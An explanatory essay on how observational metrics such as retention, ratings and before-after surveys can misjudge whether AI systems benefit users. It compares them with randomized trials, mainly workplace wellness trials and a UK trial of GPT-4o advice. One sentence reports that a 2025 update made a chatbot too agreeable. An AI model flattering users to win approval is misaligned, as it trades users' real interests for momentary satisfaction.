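# Why observational metrics can overstate how much AI systems benefit their users

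## What would it mean for an AI system to benefit its users?

Companies and researchers usually judge whether an AI system helps people by measuring how many users come back, how they rate the answers, and how much time they think they save. These are observational metrics, meaning that nobody was assigned to use or not use the system. In a randomized trial, chance decides who is offered the system, so the groups differ on average only in the offer. The two methods can give very different results. Employees who joined a workplace wellness program in Illinois looked healthier and cheaper to insure than colleagues who didn't join, but a randomized trial of the same program found almost no effect. Observational metrics may similarly overstate the benefits of an AI system. They may also make a helpful system look useless or harmful.

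An AI system benefits a user if that person fares better with it than they would have without it. Researchers can observe only one of these two outcomes. If someone talks to a chatbot through a bad month, a researcher can record her state of mind at the end of the month, but not the state of mind she would have reached without the chatbot. Taking the chatbot away the next month won't reveal it either, because by then she and her troubles will have changed.

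*Randomized Trials*, a textbook chapter by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, illustrates the point with two imaginary students choosing whether to buy health insurance. Khuzdar is frail and would score 3 on a five-point health scale without insurance and 4 with it, so he buys it. Maria is robust and would score 5 either way, so she doesn't. Insurance raises Khuzdar's score by a point, but an observer who sees an insured student at 4 and an uninsured one at 5 might conclude that it lowers health by a point. The observer can't see that Khuzdar would have been two points behind Maria without insurance.

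A claim that an AI system benefits its users is incomplete unless it specifies what they would do without the system. A person who gives up an AI tutor might use a textbook, ask a friend, switch to a rival chatbot or do nothing, and a tutor that is better than nothing may be no better than the textbook.

### Selection bias

The arithmetic of the two students carries over to groups. Write Y₁ for the outcome a person would have with the system and Y₀ for the outcome the same person would have without it. Let D = 1 for users and D = 0 for non-users, and let E[Y | D = 1] stand for the average of Y among users. Angrist and Pischke derive the following identity in *The Experimental Ideal*, a chapter of another textbook:

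observed difference = effect on users + selection bias

E[Y₁ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 0] = (E[Y₁ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 1]) + (E[Y₀ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 0])

The right-hand side comes from subtracting and adding back E[Y₀ | D = 1], the average outcome users would have had without the system. Because this quantity cancels, the equation holds for any values, but it is also the only quantity in the equation that nobody can observe. Selection bias is the difference in average outcomes between users and non-users that would exist even if nobody used the system.

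Suppose that users of a chatbot average 7.2 on a ten-point wellbeing scale and non-users average 6.7, a gap of 0.5. Suppose also that the users would have averaged 7.1 without the chatbot, though no one could observe this. Then the chatbot's effect on its users is 7.2 − 7.1 = 0.1. The other four-fifths of the gap, 7.1 − 6.7 = 0.4, is selection bias, a difference that would exist even without the chatbot.

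Now suppose the people who take up the chatbot are lonely and unwell. Non-users still average 6.7. The users would have averaged 5.7 without the chatbot, and it raises their average to 6.2. The effect is now 0.5, five times as large as before, but the selection bias is −1.0, so the observed difference is −0.5. Anyone who saw only the 6.2 and the 6.7 would conclude that the chatbot makes people worse off.

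Both patterns turn up in real health data. In a 2005 American survey that Angrist and Pischke tabulate, people who had spent a night in hospital during the past year rated their health at 2.79 on average, on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), against 2.07 for everyone else. This is probably because sick people go to hospital, though hospitals could also be making people sicker. Health insurance shows the opposite pattern. Insured Americans rate their health 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than uninsured ones on a five-point scale, but they also have more money and nearly three more years of schooling. Comparing only people with equal schooling would remove that one difference, but, as *Randomized Trials* points out, groups that differ in many ways a survey can record probably also differ in ways it can't.

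### Wellbeing and its proxies

Saying that someone "fares better" requires choosing an outcome. For a coding tool, the outcome might be working software, and for a tutor, it might be an exam score some weeks later. For systems that people consult about their lives, the outcome is mostly wellbeing, or how well a person's life is going.

Philosophers disagree about what it means to benefit someone. In the Gradient essay *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo contrast hedonist theories, on which only pleasure and the absence of suffering matter, with theories on which a life goes well when the person's desires are fulfilled, whatever the person feels. They conclude that it is possible to measure something useful without settling the dispute.

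Statistical agencies took that practical route some time ago. OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), guidance from an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, divides subjective wellbeing into three parts. Life evaluation is a person's considered judgment of their life. Affect is what they feel, usually over a short period. Eudaimonia is the sense that one is living well and that what one does has meaning. The companion chapter, OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), provides survey questions. For surveys with room for only one, it recommends "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered from 0 to 10. Another question asks how worthwhile people find the things they do. Questions about affect ask how happy, worried, calm or sad the person was yesterday. The OECD advises against using the affect questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000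 people, because any one person's previous day may have been unusual.

Studies of AI more often use clinical questionnaires. The PHQ-9 has nine items on symptoms of depression, the GAD-7 has seven on anxiety, and the UCLA scale covers loneliness. Researchers have checked that people get similar scores when they answer these questionnaires twice and that the scores correlate with related outcomes. Because the scales have different ranges, researchers often express changes in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores vary.

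A questionnaire is still only a proxy, a measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. Some proxies are much less closely related to that outcome. A thumbs-up on a piece of advice, for example, may reflect only that the user liked reading it. A proxy can improve when the outcome doesn't, even if the groups being compared are perfectly matched. This error is separate from selection bias, which comes from differences in who the users are and can occur even with a perfect measure. Measuring wellbeing better therefore won't remove selection bias, and a bad proxy remains a problem even with a fairer comparison group.

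### The common metrics and what they leave out

Usage and retention are the easiest figures to collect because the product already logs them. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back because ChatGPT is useful. The post also says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Return rates don't show why people came back or what they would have done otherwise.

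Engagement metrics are even more tempting as measures of benefit when they correlate with recovery. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of the mental health chatbot Ash, found that people who used the app more regularly improved more. It suggests that encouraging users to return regularly may do more good than lengthening their conversations. That may be true, but people who are already recovering may also find it easier to keep up a routine, and people whom the app isn't helping have good reason to stop opening it. Either pattern would produce the same correlation even if the app had no effect.

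Ratings leave out people who have stopped using a system. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed active users of AI chat assistants, so people who had tried an assistant and disliked it were unlikely to be included. More than half of the ChatGPT users in its sample had been using it for over 18 months. Ratings also reward answers that please users in the moment. OpenAI admitted that a 2025 update had made its model too agreeable, and said it was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether users liked the answer. Ratings can also miss a benefit. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), students learned more with AI, but their course evaluations did not detectably change.

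Surveys of time saved rely partly on guesses. A programmer who says that an assistant saved her two hours knows roughly how long the job took, but she has to guess how long it would have taken without the assistant. Her figure also leaves out the quality of the work and any time she or a colleague later spends fixing it.

Mood change within a conversation looks closer to wellbeing. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) identified 131,484 emotional or personal conversations among about 4.5 million. In those with at least six messages from the user, it compared the sentiment of the user's first three messages with that of the last three. Conversations about advice, coaching, counseling and companionship typically ended slightly more positively than they began. The researchers decline to call this a lasting benefit, because they measured the language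 people used in single conversations and not how those people felt. In a footnote, they raise the concern that people open by describing a problem, which sounds negative, and then discuss it in more neutral words. Some of the same shift might therefore appear even if the AI only asked questions and gave no help. The six-message minimum also excludes anyone who gave up early.

Before-and-after surveys follow people beyond the conversation. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults who used Ash. After ten weeks, depression scores had fallen by 0.93 SD and anxiety scores by 0.79 SD. Those are large drops, but the study had no comparison group and included only people who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7 at the start.

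That entry rule makes regression to the mean likely, because people selected for an extreme score tend to score closer to their average next time. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recounts how Francis Galton described the effect over a century ago, after noticing that tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than they are. Suppose someone's depression score varies between 6 and 12. She can enter a study with a cut-off of 10 only in a bad week, and most of her later weeks will be better than that one. Bad weeks are also when people look for help. *The need to control for regression to the mean* explains that a treatment started at the worst point will therefore usually be followed by improvement, even if the treatment doesn't work.

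Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not just spontaneous remission*, studied 8,744 patients of a Swedish clinic that provides therapy over the internet. On average, the patients had already improved between the screening questionnaire and the start of treatment, though the amount varied a lot by diagnosis. If symptoms were simply drifting back to normal, patients who waited longer should have improved more, but waiting time only weakly predicted improvement. Huhn and colleagues therefore take faster explanations seriously: people may overstate their symptoms when asking for help, answer differently once they know the questions, or pass a cut-off through a chance error in the score. In the three depression trials used in *Minimal clinically important difference on the Beck Depression Inventory*, patients who said they felt "the same" had nonetheless improved by 4.4 to 6.4 points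 on the questionnaire.

Hull and colleagues concede that spontaneous remission or placebo effects may explain their result, but they note that the gains exceed the 16% improvement typical of control groups in therapy research. This is a reasonable first check, but those control groups consisted of different people recruited under different rules, so the comparison has its own selection problem. Hull and colleagues also excluded anyone who left before completing a follow-up survey.

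Comparing users with non-users avoids some of this by including a second group, but it is subject to selection bias. So is comparing heavy users with light ones, even within an experiment. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a study in which the assigned conditions had no significant effects, while heavier voluntary use was associated with worse outcomes. Because the amount of use was not randomized, heavier use may have caused the worse outcomes or resulted from them.

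### What randomization adds

Random assignment makes whether someone gets the system independent of what kind of person they are. With only two people, one may happen to be more cheerful, but with enough people the two groups will be nearly alike in schooling, loneliness, optimism and everything else, including traits that no one thought to measure. The average Y₀ is then about the same in both groups, so the selection bias term is close to zero. Researchers can also randomize who gives up a system. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned some users of AI assistants to abstain for 14 days and others for one day.

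People don't always follow their random assignment. Suppose a company randomly offers the chatbot from the earlier example to 1,000 of 2,000 people, and 400 of them accept. Those 400 average 7.2 with the chatbot and the 600 who decline average 6.7, so everyone offered it averages 6.90. The 1,000 people who weren't offered it include about 400 who would have accepted. Those 400 average 7.1 without the chatbot and the rest average 6.7, so the whole group averages 6.86.

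The difference of 0.04 is the intention-to-treat effect, which compares the average outcome of everyone offered the system with that of everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. Dropping the people who never opened the app would bring back selection bias, because it would compare 400 willing adopters with a group that mixes willing and unwilling people.

The company wants to know what the offer achieves, and that effect is 0.04. A user wants to know what the chatbot does for people who take it up. If the offer does nothing for those who decline it, the entire 0.04 must come from the 40% who accepted. The effect on participants, meaning those who take part because of the offer, is therefore 0.04 ÷ 0.40 = 0.1, which matches the figure that only the omniscient observer knew before. In encouragement designs, researchers randomize an invitation but leave access open, so some people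 in the other group commonly find the chatbot by themselves. The divisor is then the difference between the two groups' participation rates.

The division also widens the uncertainty. If the trial estimates that the intention-to-treat effect is between −0.02 and 0.10, the effect on participants is between −0.05 and 0.25. This effect also describes people whom an offer can persuade to participate, and they may not resemble the enthusiasts who signed up on the first day.

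Randomized trials avoid selection bias, but they can still measure a bad proxy for benefit. Technology companies constantly run such trials as A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a score built at Meta to forecast the results of A/B tests on a conversational assistant. Over 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the score never predicted a significant gain where the test found a significant loss, or the reverse. But the outcome in those tests was engagement over seven days, and as Li and colleagues write, "Engagement is not user welfare." One ingredient of the score was a model trained to predict whether a user would return within six hours. Someone may return that soon because the assistant helped, or because it didn't and the problem is still there, and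 the return looks the same in the data.

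## What did randomized trials of workplace wellness programs find?

A workplace wellness program typically screens employees for health risks, asks about their habits, and offers classes or coaching on diet, exercise, smoking and similar topics. Around 2010, most published research suggested that these programs paid for themselves several times over. The best-known figures come from *Workplace Wellness Programs Can Generate Savings*, by Baicker, Cutler and Song (2010), a review that pooled earlier studies. It estimated that medical costs fall by about $3.27, and absence costs by about $2.73, for every dollar an employer spends.

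The US Affordable Care Act of 2010 encouraged the programs by letting employers offer rewards worth up to 30% of the cost of health coverage. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2019) puts the industry's revenue at $8 billion, more than three times its 2010 level, and says the programs reached over 50 million workers.

The 2010 review was careful. Baicker and colleagues started with more than 100 peer-reviewed studies and kept the equivalent of 36 that had a comparison group. Of these, 22 measured medical costs, but only 15 reported what the program cost. The average return in those 15 was $3.37 per dollar. For the other seven, the reviewers assumed the average cost from those 15, $144 per employee per year, which lowered the average return across all 22 to $3.27.

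Baicker and colleagues also checked whether better studies found smaller savings. Nine studies had either assigned employees at random or matched each participant with a similar non-participant, and these showed a return of $3.36. Six studies with looser comparison groups showed $2.38. This is only weak evidence that healthy volunteers didn't produce the savings. A better comparison group should shrink savings that come from healthy volunteers, but matching usually meant finding a colleague of the same age and sex, and two 45-year-old women can differ in almost everything else that affects a medical bill. Baicker and colleagues acknowledged that self-selection was still an important limitation in these nine studies. They also suspected that the companies running programs were the ones that expected the most from them, and that studies finding savings were more likely to be published.

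Many of the 22 studies tried to correct for selection by comparing changes in cost instead of levels, but that doesn't always work. In one study in the review's tables, participants cost $1,616 a year before the program, while the comparison group cost $500. Half a year later the figures were $1,185 and $419. Participants' costs had fallen by about $350 more, which counts as a saving under this method. But regression to the mean would probably have narrowed so large a gap even without the program.

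### The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study

The economists Jones, Molitor and Reif designed their own wellness program so that they could assign access by lottery. In July 2016 they invited 12,459 employees of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign to complete a 15-minute survey for a $30 gift card, and 4,834 did. They randomly selected 3,300 of these people to have access to the program, called iThrive, and excluded the other 1,534.

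iThrive had the components that wellness experts recommend. Employees could take paid time off for a health screening, and then filled in an online questionnaire about their habits, which gave them a scorecard with areas to improve. Anyone who finished both could sign up for an activity each semester, such as tai chi, weight management or a class on living with a chronic disease. Completing everything in the first year earned between $50 and $350, with the amount also set at random. Of the 3,300 people offered the program, 56% completed the screening and the questionnaire, 27% finished an autumn activity and 22% finished a spring one. Most employers do worse than that. In a survey of companies with wellness programs, fewer than half of eligible employees completed a screening.

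Jones and colleagues measured later outcomes using follow-up surveys and records that were not self-reported: insurance claims, personnel files, card swipes at the campus gym, and published results from the Illinois Marathon and its shorter races.

After a year, the program had no statistically significant effect on 40 of the 42 outcomes examined, meaning that chance could easily account for the differences. Medical spending averaged $11 a month more among people offered the program. Their sick leave, salaries, promotions, gym visits and race entries were about the same as those of people who weren't offered it. The two exceptions both came from the survey. People offered the program were 3.9 percentage points more likely to say they had ever had a health screening, and 5.7 points more likely to say that management made health and safety a priority. Both results remained significant after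 a correction for the number of tests, which was needed because testing 42 outcomes would produce about two significant results by chance, on average, even if the program had no effect.

The program ran for a second year. By the 24-month survey the effect on beliefs about management had faded, while the effect on screening remained. After 30 months of claims and personnel records, the two groups still did not differ detectably in medical spending, sick leave, promotions or departures.

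### Who joined

The employees who chose to take part already spent less on medical care and exercised more before iThrive began. In the 13 months before the program, those who later completed the screening and questionnaire spent $115 a month less on medical care than those who didn't, a gap equal to 24% of average spending. They went to the campus gym about two more days a year (the average was seven) and were 8.9 percentage points more likely to have run in one of the marathon events, which 11.8% of the whole group had done.

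Participants were less likely than non-participants to have had very high medical bills, but they were also less likely to have had none, so they weren't simply the healthier employees. The program appealed most to people with moderate medical spending, who saw a doctor now and then. It also drew fewer people from the bottom and top of the pay scale.

Participants looked worse on some measures of work. They were 5.8 percentage points less likely to work more than 50 hours a week, and they had taken about half a day more sick leave in the previous year, though the sick-leave difference is not statistically clear. A naive comparison would therefore have made iThrive look bad for productivity when judged by hours worked, but good for health when judged by medical bills. The direction of selection bias depended on the outcome, even within one program and one group.

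### The same program evaluated in two ways

Jones and colleagues knew everyone's lottery assignment, so they could evaluate iThrive in two ways. For the randomized estimate, they used the lottery to calculate the program's effect on participants. For the observational estimate, they looked only at the 3,300 people offered the program and compared those who joined with those who didn't, as an employer without a control group would have to do.

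The researchers then adjusted the observational estimate about as thoroughly as their data allowed. They used a statistical procedure to select control variables from a long list that included earlier values of the outcomes, age, sex, pay, answers to the first survey, and combinations of these. The randomized figures below are similarly adjusted, mainly to make them more precise.

| First-year outcome | Randomized | Observational, unadjusted | Observational, adjusted |
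|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | +$52 | −$137 | −$104 |
| Ran in a 2017 marathon event | −1.1 points | +5.9 points | +2.4 points |
| Gym visits per year | +0.8 | +3.5 | +2.2 |
| Left the university | −2.3 points | −8.0 points | −6.3 points |
| Ever had a health screening | +5.6 points | +7.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Says management prioritizes health and safety | +7.7 points | −0.4 points | −0.7 points |

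An employer with only the observational figures would have seen a saving of $104 a month, or about $1,250 a year. iThrive cost $271 per participant, so it would have appeared to return more than four dollars for every dollar spent, which is in the same range as the returns reported in the older literature. The randomized estimate is an increase in spending, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

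To judge how much of this disagreement could be due to chance, Jones and colleagues checked whether each observational figure fell inside the randomized estimate's confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the trial's data. For medical spending and race participation, the observational figure lies outside even the 99% interval. For gym visits, it lies just inside the 95% interval, so chance could explain that gap.

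This check somewhat overstates how strongly the trial contradicts the observational figure, because it treats that figure as exact when it has its own margin of error. If the errors in the two estimates are roughly independent, the gap for race participation is about 2.8 times its standard error, which is still clear. The gap for medical spending is only about 1.8 times its standard error, slightly below the usual threshold of two. The researchers also hadn't planned the observational analysis in advance, unlike the main one.

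The better evidence that selection explains the spending gap is that the gap predated the program. Future participants were spending $115 a month less than non-participants before anyone was screened and $137 a month less in the year afterwards, so the program could explain very little of the gap. Adjustment removed only about a quarter of the $137, though it should have corrected for selection.

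The last two rows of the table are a useful corrective to the idea that observational figures are always too high, or always wrong. On screening, the two methods nearly agree. On beliefs about management, the observational method missed an effect that the lottery revealed. One likely reason is that the offer itself changed people's minds. An employee who gets a letter offering free screenings and paid time off may conclude that management cares about health, whether or not she goes. If so, participants and non-participants would both have changed their views, and comparing them with each other would show nothing. (In that case the 7.7 points would also be too high as an effect on participants, since it assumes that people who declined were unaffected. The 5.7-point difference between everyone offered the program and everyone else doesn't need that assumption.)

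### A second trial, at a warehouse retailer

Zirui Song and Katherine Baicker, who wrote the optimistic 2010 review with a colleague, ran the other large trial. They ran it at BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of warehouse stores in the eastern United States with a very different workforce from a university's. J-PAL's *Workplace Wellness Programs to Improve Employee Health Behaviors in the United States*, a summary by a research center that promotes randomized trials, gives average pay there as about $25,000 a year for full-time workers and $10,000 for part-time ones.

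Song and Baicker randomized whole worksites instead of individuals. Colleagues may take up exercise together or talk about what they learned in a class, and randomizing individuals can miss such effects or let them spread to the control group. (This spread was probably minor in Illinois, where only 3% of the control group said they had discussed iThrive with coworkers.) Randomizing worksites makes the estimates less precise, because people at the same store share managers and a neighborhood, so 20 stores provide less information than 4,000 separately randomized employees would.

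*Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (2019) describes a trial in which 20 worksites with 4,037 employees received a wellness program and 140 worksites with 28,937 employees did not. Dietitians taught eight modules on topics such as nutrition, physical activity and stress. After 18 months, 69.8% of survey respondents at worksites with the program said they exercised regularly, compared with 61.9% at control sites. They were also more likely to say they were actively managing their weight (69.2% compared with 54.7%).

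Those were the only two significant effects among 80 outcomes. The other 27 self-reported measures, including sleep quality and food choices, showed no significant effects, and neither did ten clinical measures such as cholesterol, blood pressure and body mass index, 38 measures of medical spending and use, or three measures of absence, job tenure and performance.

The pattern held in the three-year results, which MedCity News reported in *In another blow to workplace wellness programs, study finds no improvement*. The study compared 25 worksites that received the program with 135 that didn't. Employees at the program's worksites still reported healthier behavior, but health outcomes, medical spending, absenteeism and job performance did not differ significantly. Only about 28% of employees at those sites had completed even one module, so the program might have had a larger effect on participants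 than the average across all employees shows.

### Better answers without better health

Selection bias can't explain why employees at BJ's said they exercised more, because a lottery decided which stores got the program. They may really have exercised more. If eight more people in a hundred took regular walks, a store's average cholesterol might not change within 18 months, and J-PAL suggests that offering the program to whole worksites may have changed their culture. But after 18 months of being told to exercise, employees would also know which answer was expected. Researchers call it a demand effect when participants change their answers because they guess what the researchers hope to hear. Participation in the surveys and screenings also ranged from only about 34% to 45% across the two groups. If the program made enthusiasts a little more willing to respond, the survey averages would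 rise even if nobody changed their habits.

The Illinois trial found a similar mismatch with better measurements. In *Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health, Health Beliefs*, Reif, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked employees to estimate their chances of having high cholesterol, high blood pressure, impaired blood sugar or a body mass index above 30. Clinicians then tested the employees for these conditions. Employees offered iThrive rated their combined risk 0.07 SD lower than the control group did, a small but statistically significant difference. Their clinical measurements were not detectably better, with an average effect of 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.04).

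One self-reported result was more substantial. After 24 months, 92.2% of those offered the program said they had a primary care doctor, compared with 86.1% of the control group. Having one could be beneficial in the long run, though Reif and colleagues found no increase in visits to primary care doctors.

Employees' opinions of a wellness program may still matter to an employer deciding whether to keep it. Song and Baicker wrote in the Washington Post, as quoted by MedCity News, that employees seemed to value the program and that it might be worth offering as a perk. They called the evidence "underwhelming" if the aim was to save money or improve chronic conditions. An employee survey could easily support offering the program as a perk and be mistaken for evidence that it saves money or improves chronic conditions.

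### An observational study that found no benefit

Not every observational study of workplace wellness programs finds a benefit. In *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (2024), William Fleming used survey data on 46,336 workers in 233 organizations to compare participants and non-participants in resilience training, mindfulness classes, wellbeing apps and similar programs. Participants were no better off on multiple measures of subjective wellbeing. Fleming suggests that these programs don't give workers the resources they need to cope with the demands of their jobs.

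This fits the American trials, and it may well be right. But Fleming's data can't establish it, because they compare different people at a single point in time. Selection bias could be hiding an effect in either direction. If stressed workers are more likely to sign up for resilience training, they would have scored below their colleagues without it, and a result of "no better off" could mean that the training raised them to their colleagues' level. If cheerful, conscientious people sign up, as the Illinois runners did, the same result could mean that the training did harm. Fleming examines selection bias, but without earlier measurements of the same workers or random assignment to training, the survey can't show the direction of the bias. Critics of wellness programs who reject favorable observational studies have to be equally suspicious of this one.

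### Publication bias

Lack of randomization can't fully explain why earlier studies disagreed with the Illinois trial. Jones and colleagues collected 112 earlier estimates of the effect of wellness programs on medical spending and absenteeism, and found that 94 of them (84%) lay outside the 95% confidence intervals from their own trial. Among estimates from earlier randomized trials, which don't have the ordinary kind of selection bias, the share was even higher, at 21 of 22.

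Publication bias is one explanation. When studies with striking results are more likely to be published, the published average is more impressive than the average of all the studies conducted. Suppose researchers run 100 small trials of a program that saves a little money. In 20 of them, chance exaggerates the saving enough to make it statistically significant. If journals publish all 20 but only a third of the other 80, then 20 of the 47 published trials, or 43%, report an exaggerated saving. This can happen even if every trial was conducted honestly and randomized properly.

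Using the 40 earlier estimates that came with standard errors, Jones and colleagues calculated that statistically insignificant results were only about one-third as likely to be published as significant reductions in spending or absence. After they corrected for this, the average effect in those studies still pointed towards savings, but it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The 84% figure needs care, however, because it counts how many earlier point estimates fall outside the Illinois interval but ignores how uncertain those estimates were. A small trial of a useless program will often produce an estimate well away from zero by chance, and that estimate can fall outside a larger trial's narrow interval without any real conflict between the two. Some of the earlier programs may also have been better than iThrive or better suited to their employees. Many earlier trials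 tested a single component, such as paying people to lose weight, rather than a whole program.

The Illinois trial's best estimate is that medical spending rose slightly, but the program could still have paid for itself. The trial's 99% confidence interval excludes the 2010 review's estimate of $3.27 in medical savings per dollar spent, but includes savings of up to $2.61. The narrower 95% interval includes savings of $21 a month, or $252 a year, per person offered the program. The first-year cost was $152, excluding paid time off and the fixed expense of running the program.

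### Limits and replies to critics

The Illinois trial took place at one university and covered only the 39% of employees who answered the first survey. These people already had lower medical spending and more gym visits than colleagues who didn't answer. The lottery made the comparison among them fair, but the trial didn't measure how iThrive would have affected everyone else. Smokers and people with high medical costs might have the most to gain from a wellness program, and Jones and colleagues suggest that they may be the ones who decline to join even when offered money. Some subgroup could also have benefited in ways the average effect doesn't show. Reif and colleagues compared groups by sex, age, race, job type and salary and found few differences, none of which showed a clear improvement in any group's measured health.

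Some effects might also take longer to appear, but there is little later evidence so far. *Outcomes Associated with Participation in the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study* (Payne, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used three years of follow-up surveys and found no significant difference in absenteeism between the two groups.

Several critics wrote to the journal that had published the clinical results, and the Illinois team replied in *The Value of Randomization for Evaluating Employee Wellness Programs* (Reif, Jones and Molitor, 2020). One group of critics noted that programs vary a great deal and cited an observational study in which participation was associated with better cardiovascular health. The team agreed that a different program might produce different results, but did not accept the observational study as evidence that one had, because in their own data such a comparison had given wrong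 results even after extensive adjustment.

Another critic asked why the clinical results included no baseline measurements from 2016. The answer was that the 2016 screening was part of the program, so the control group never had one. The program's effects can still be estimated by comparing the two groups' later measurements, though a baseline would have made the estimates more precise and allowed a direct check that the groups started out alike.

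The dispute continues. Two of the critics later co-wrote *The Financial Impact of an Employee Wellness Program Focused on Cardiovascular Disease* (Boyce, DeVoe and colleagues, 2024), which attributes the mixed evidence on wellness programs to differences in design and argues that many programs aren't comprehensive enough. The paper builds on an earlier finding that nearly half of enrolled employees with moderate to high cardiovascular risk had improved on initial predictions. It may be right about program design, but regression to the mean could account for some of that improvement.

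## How do AI users select themselves into the figures, and can statistics correct for it?

An employee in Illinois mainly chose whether to join the wellness program, but people who use an AI system make several choices that affect how good it looks: whether to try it, whether to keep using it, whether to answer a survey about it, when to use it, and which of its suggestions to follow. Selection can make the system look better through one of these choices and worse through another, so no standard correction works for every figure.

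### Where selection enters

Wellbeing tools often attract people who are doing slightly worse than average. In spring 2023, anyone in the Finnish region of North Savo could fill in a wellbeing questionnaire and then sign up for BitHabit, an app for building small healthy habits. People chose BitHabit, which isn't an AI system, much as they might choose a chatbot. Rekola, Tolmunen and colleagues (2025) report in *User Archetypes of a Well-Being–Promoting Mobile App Among Adults* that 863 of the 1,646 respondents signed up. Those who signed up rated their satisfaction with life at 6.50 out of 10 on average, against 6.80 among those who didn't, and reported more problems such as money trouble or psychological impairment. Comparing the two groups' wellbeing a month later would therefore make the app look slightly worse than it was.

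Selection might reverse once people have tried the app. Rekola and colleagues conclude that those who went on to use it actively were more satisfied with their lives from the start, though the paper's figures only partly support this. If they are right, a survey of active users would overstate the app's benefits, because it would mostly reach people who were already doing well. An algorithm sorted 727 people who had started using BitHabit into three groups. The 55 active users averaged 6.42 on life satisfaction. Among those who rarely used the app, 474 "thriving" people averaged 7.49 and 198 "struggling" people averaged 4.34. Together, these two groups averaged about 6.56, slightly more than the active users. The algorithm also used life satisfaction as one of its inputs, so the groups were bound to differ in it.

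If mostly struggling people leave an app, the remaining users look better off than those who started, and they look worse off if mostly contented people leave. BitHabit seems to have lost people from both groups, perhaps because the contented ones didn't need it and the struggling ones had too much else to deal with.

Surveys also select for people who choose to answer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and approached them again about a year later. Only 439 (37.1%) answered, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The second survey's results would be too favorable if people who felt let down were less willing to answer, and too negative if people whose lives had improved lost interest in the subject. Ratings of AI output have the same problem. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the example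 of busy physicians who rate a system's complex outputs less often than medical students with more time do. If the physicians are also harder to please, the average rating will be too high.

The figures also depend on when people turn to a system. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes a hypothetical developer who wants to know whether factual answers keep people engaged with a chatbot. Students doing homework ask for facts, and they also use the chatbot more. Factual answers will therefore be correlated with higher engagement in the logs, even if they have no effect on it.

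People who turn to a chatbot in a bad week will tend to improve anyway, through regression to the mean, so before-and-after figures overstate the benefit. Comparing them with non-users in that same week understates it, because they were already doing worse. People's choices about which tasks to include can also make AI look less helpful than it is. In a trial of coding tools, developers withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and those may have been the tasks on which it helped most.

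People choose which suggestions to act on. Someone who is ready to change her life is more likely to follow a chatbot's advice, and also more likely to improve without it. Comparing people who follow advice with people who ignore it should therefore make the advice look better than it is.

### The AI Security Institute's advice trial

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) is the closest AI parallel to the Illinois study. In July 2025 the researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about it. Everyone then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, one of the most popular chatbot models at the time.

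Participants were randomly assigned to nine groups. In eight of them, people discussed a personal problem in the area they had chosen, and GPT-4o's instructions differed in how much they stressed safety, whether they asked for specific advice, and whether they included the participant's personal details. The ninth group talked about a hobby or interest. It served as an active control, meaning a comparison group that gets another activity instead of nothing. A second model checked GPT-4o's replies and blocked the few that might be harmful.

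About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later, when they were paid a higher hourly rate than in the first session. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups. They combined 90 questionnaire items on mood, depression, anxiety, sleep, social life and work into a single wellbeing score. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation close to one, so a difference of 0.1 is small.

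Among people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. Their wellbeing had improved by 0.11 more than that of people who hadn't, and they rated the advice about a point higher on a five-point scale when asked whether it had made them feel better. A company with only these figures could truthfully announce that three-quarters of its users acted on its advice, and that those who did improved more on validated questionnaires.

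The hobby group's results undermine that announcement. GPT-4o also made suggestions about hobbies, and 59.5% of this group said they had followed them. Hobby followers improved by 0.17 more than non-followers (95% interval 0.06 to 0.28), a gap at least as large as the one for personal advice. They also rated the advice about a point higher. When Luettgau and colleagues compared the randomly assigned groups, the benefit of personal advice disappeared. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed a hobby. At follow-up the difference was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04).

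The trial therefore gives no reason to think that a conversation about a personal problem does more lasting good than one about a hobby, but it doesn't prove that following advice is useless. Luettgau and colleagues suggest several explanations for the gap between followers and non-followers. Motivated people may be more likely both to follow advice and to improve. People who say they followed advice may also be inclined to say they feel better, perhaps because they think the researchers expect it. Or acting on almost any sensible suggestion may help people.

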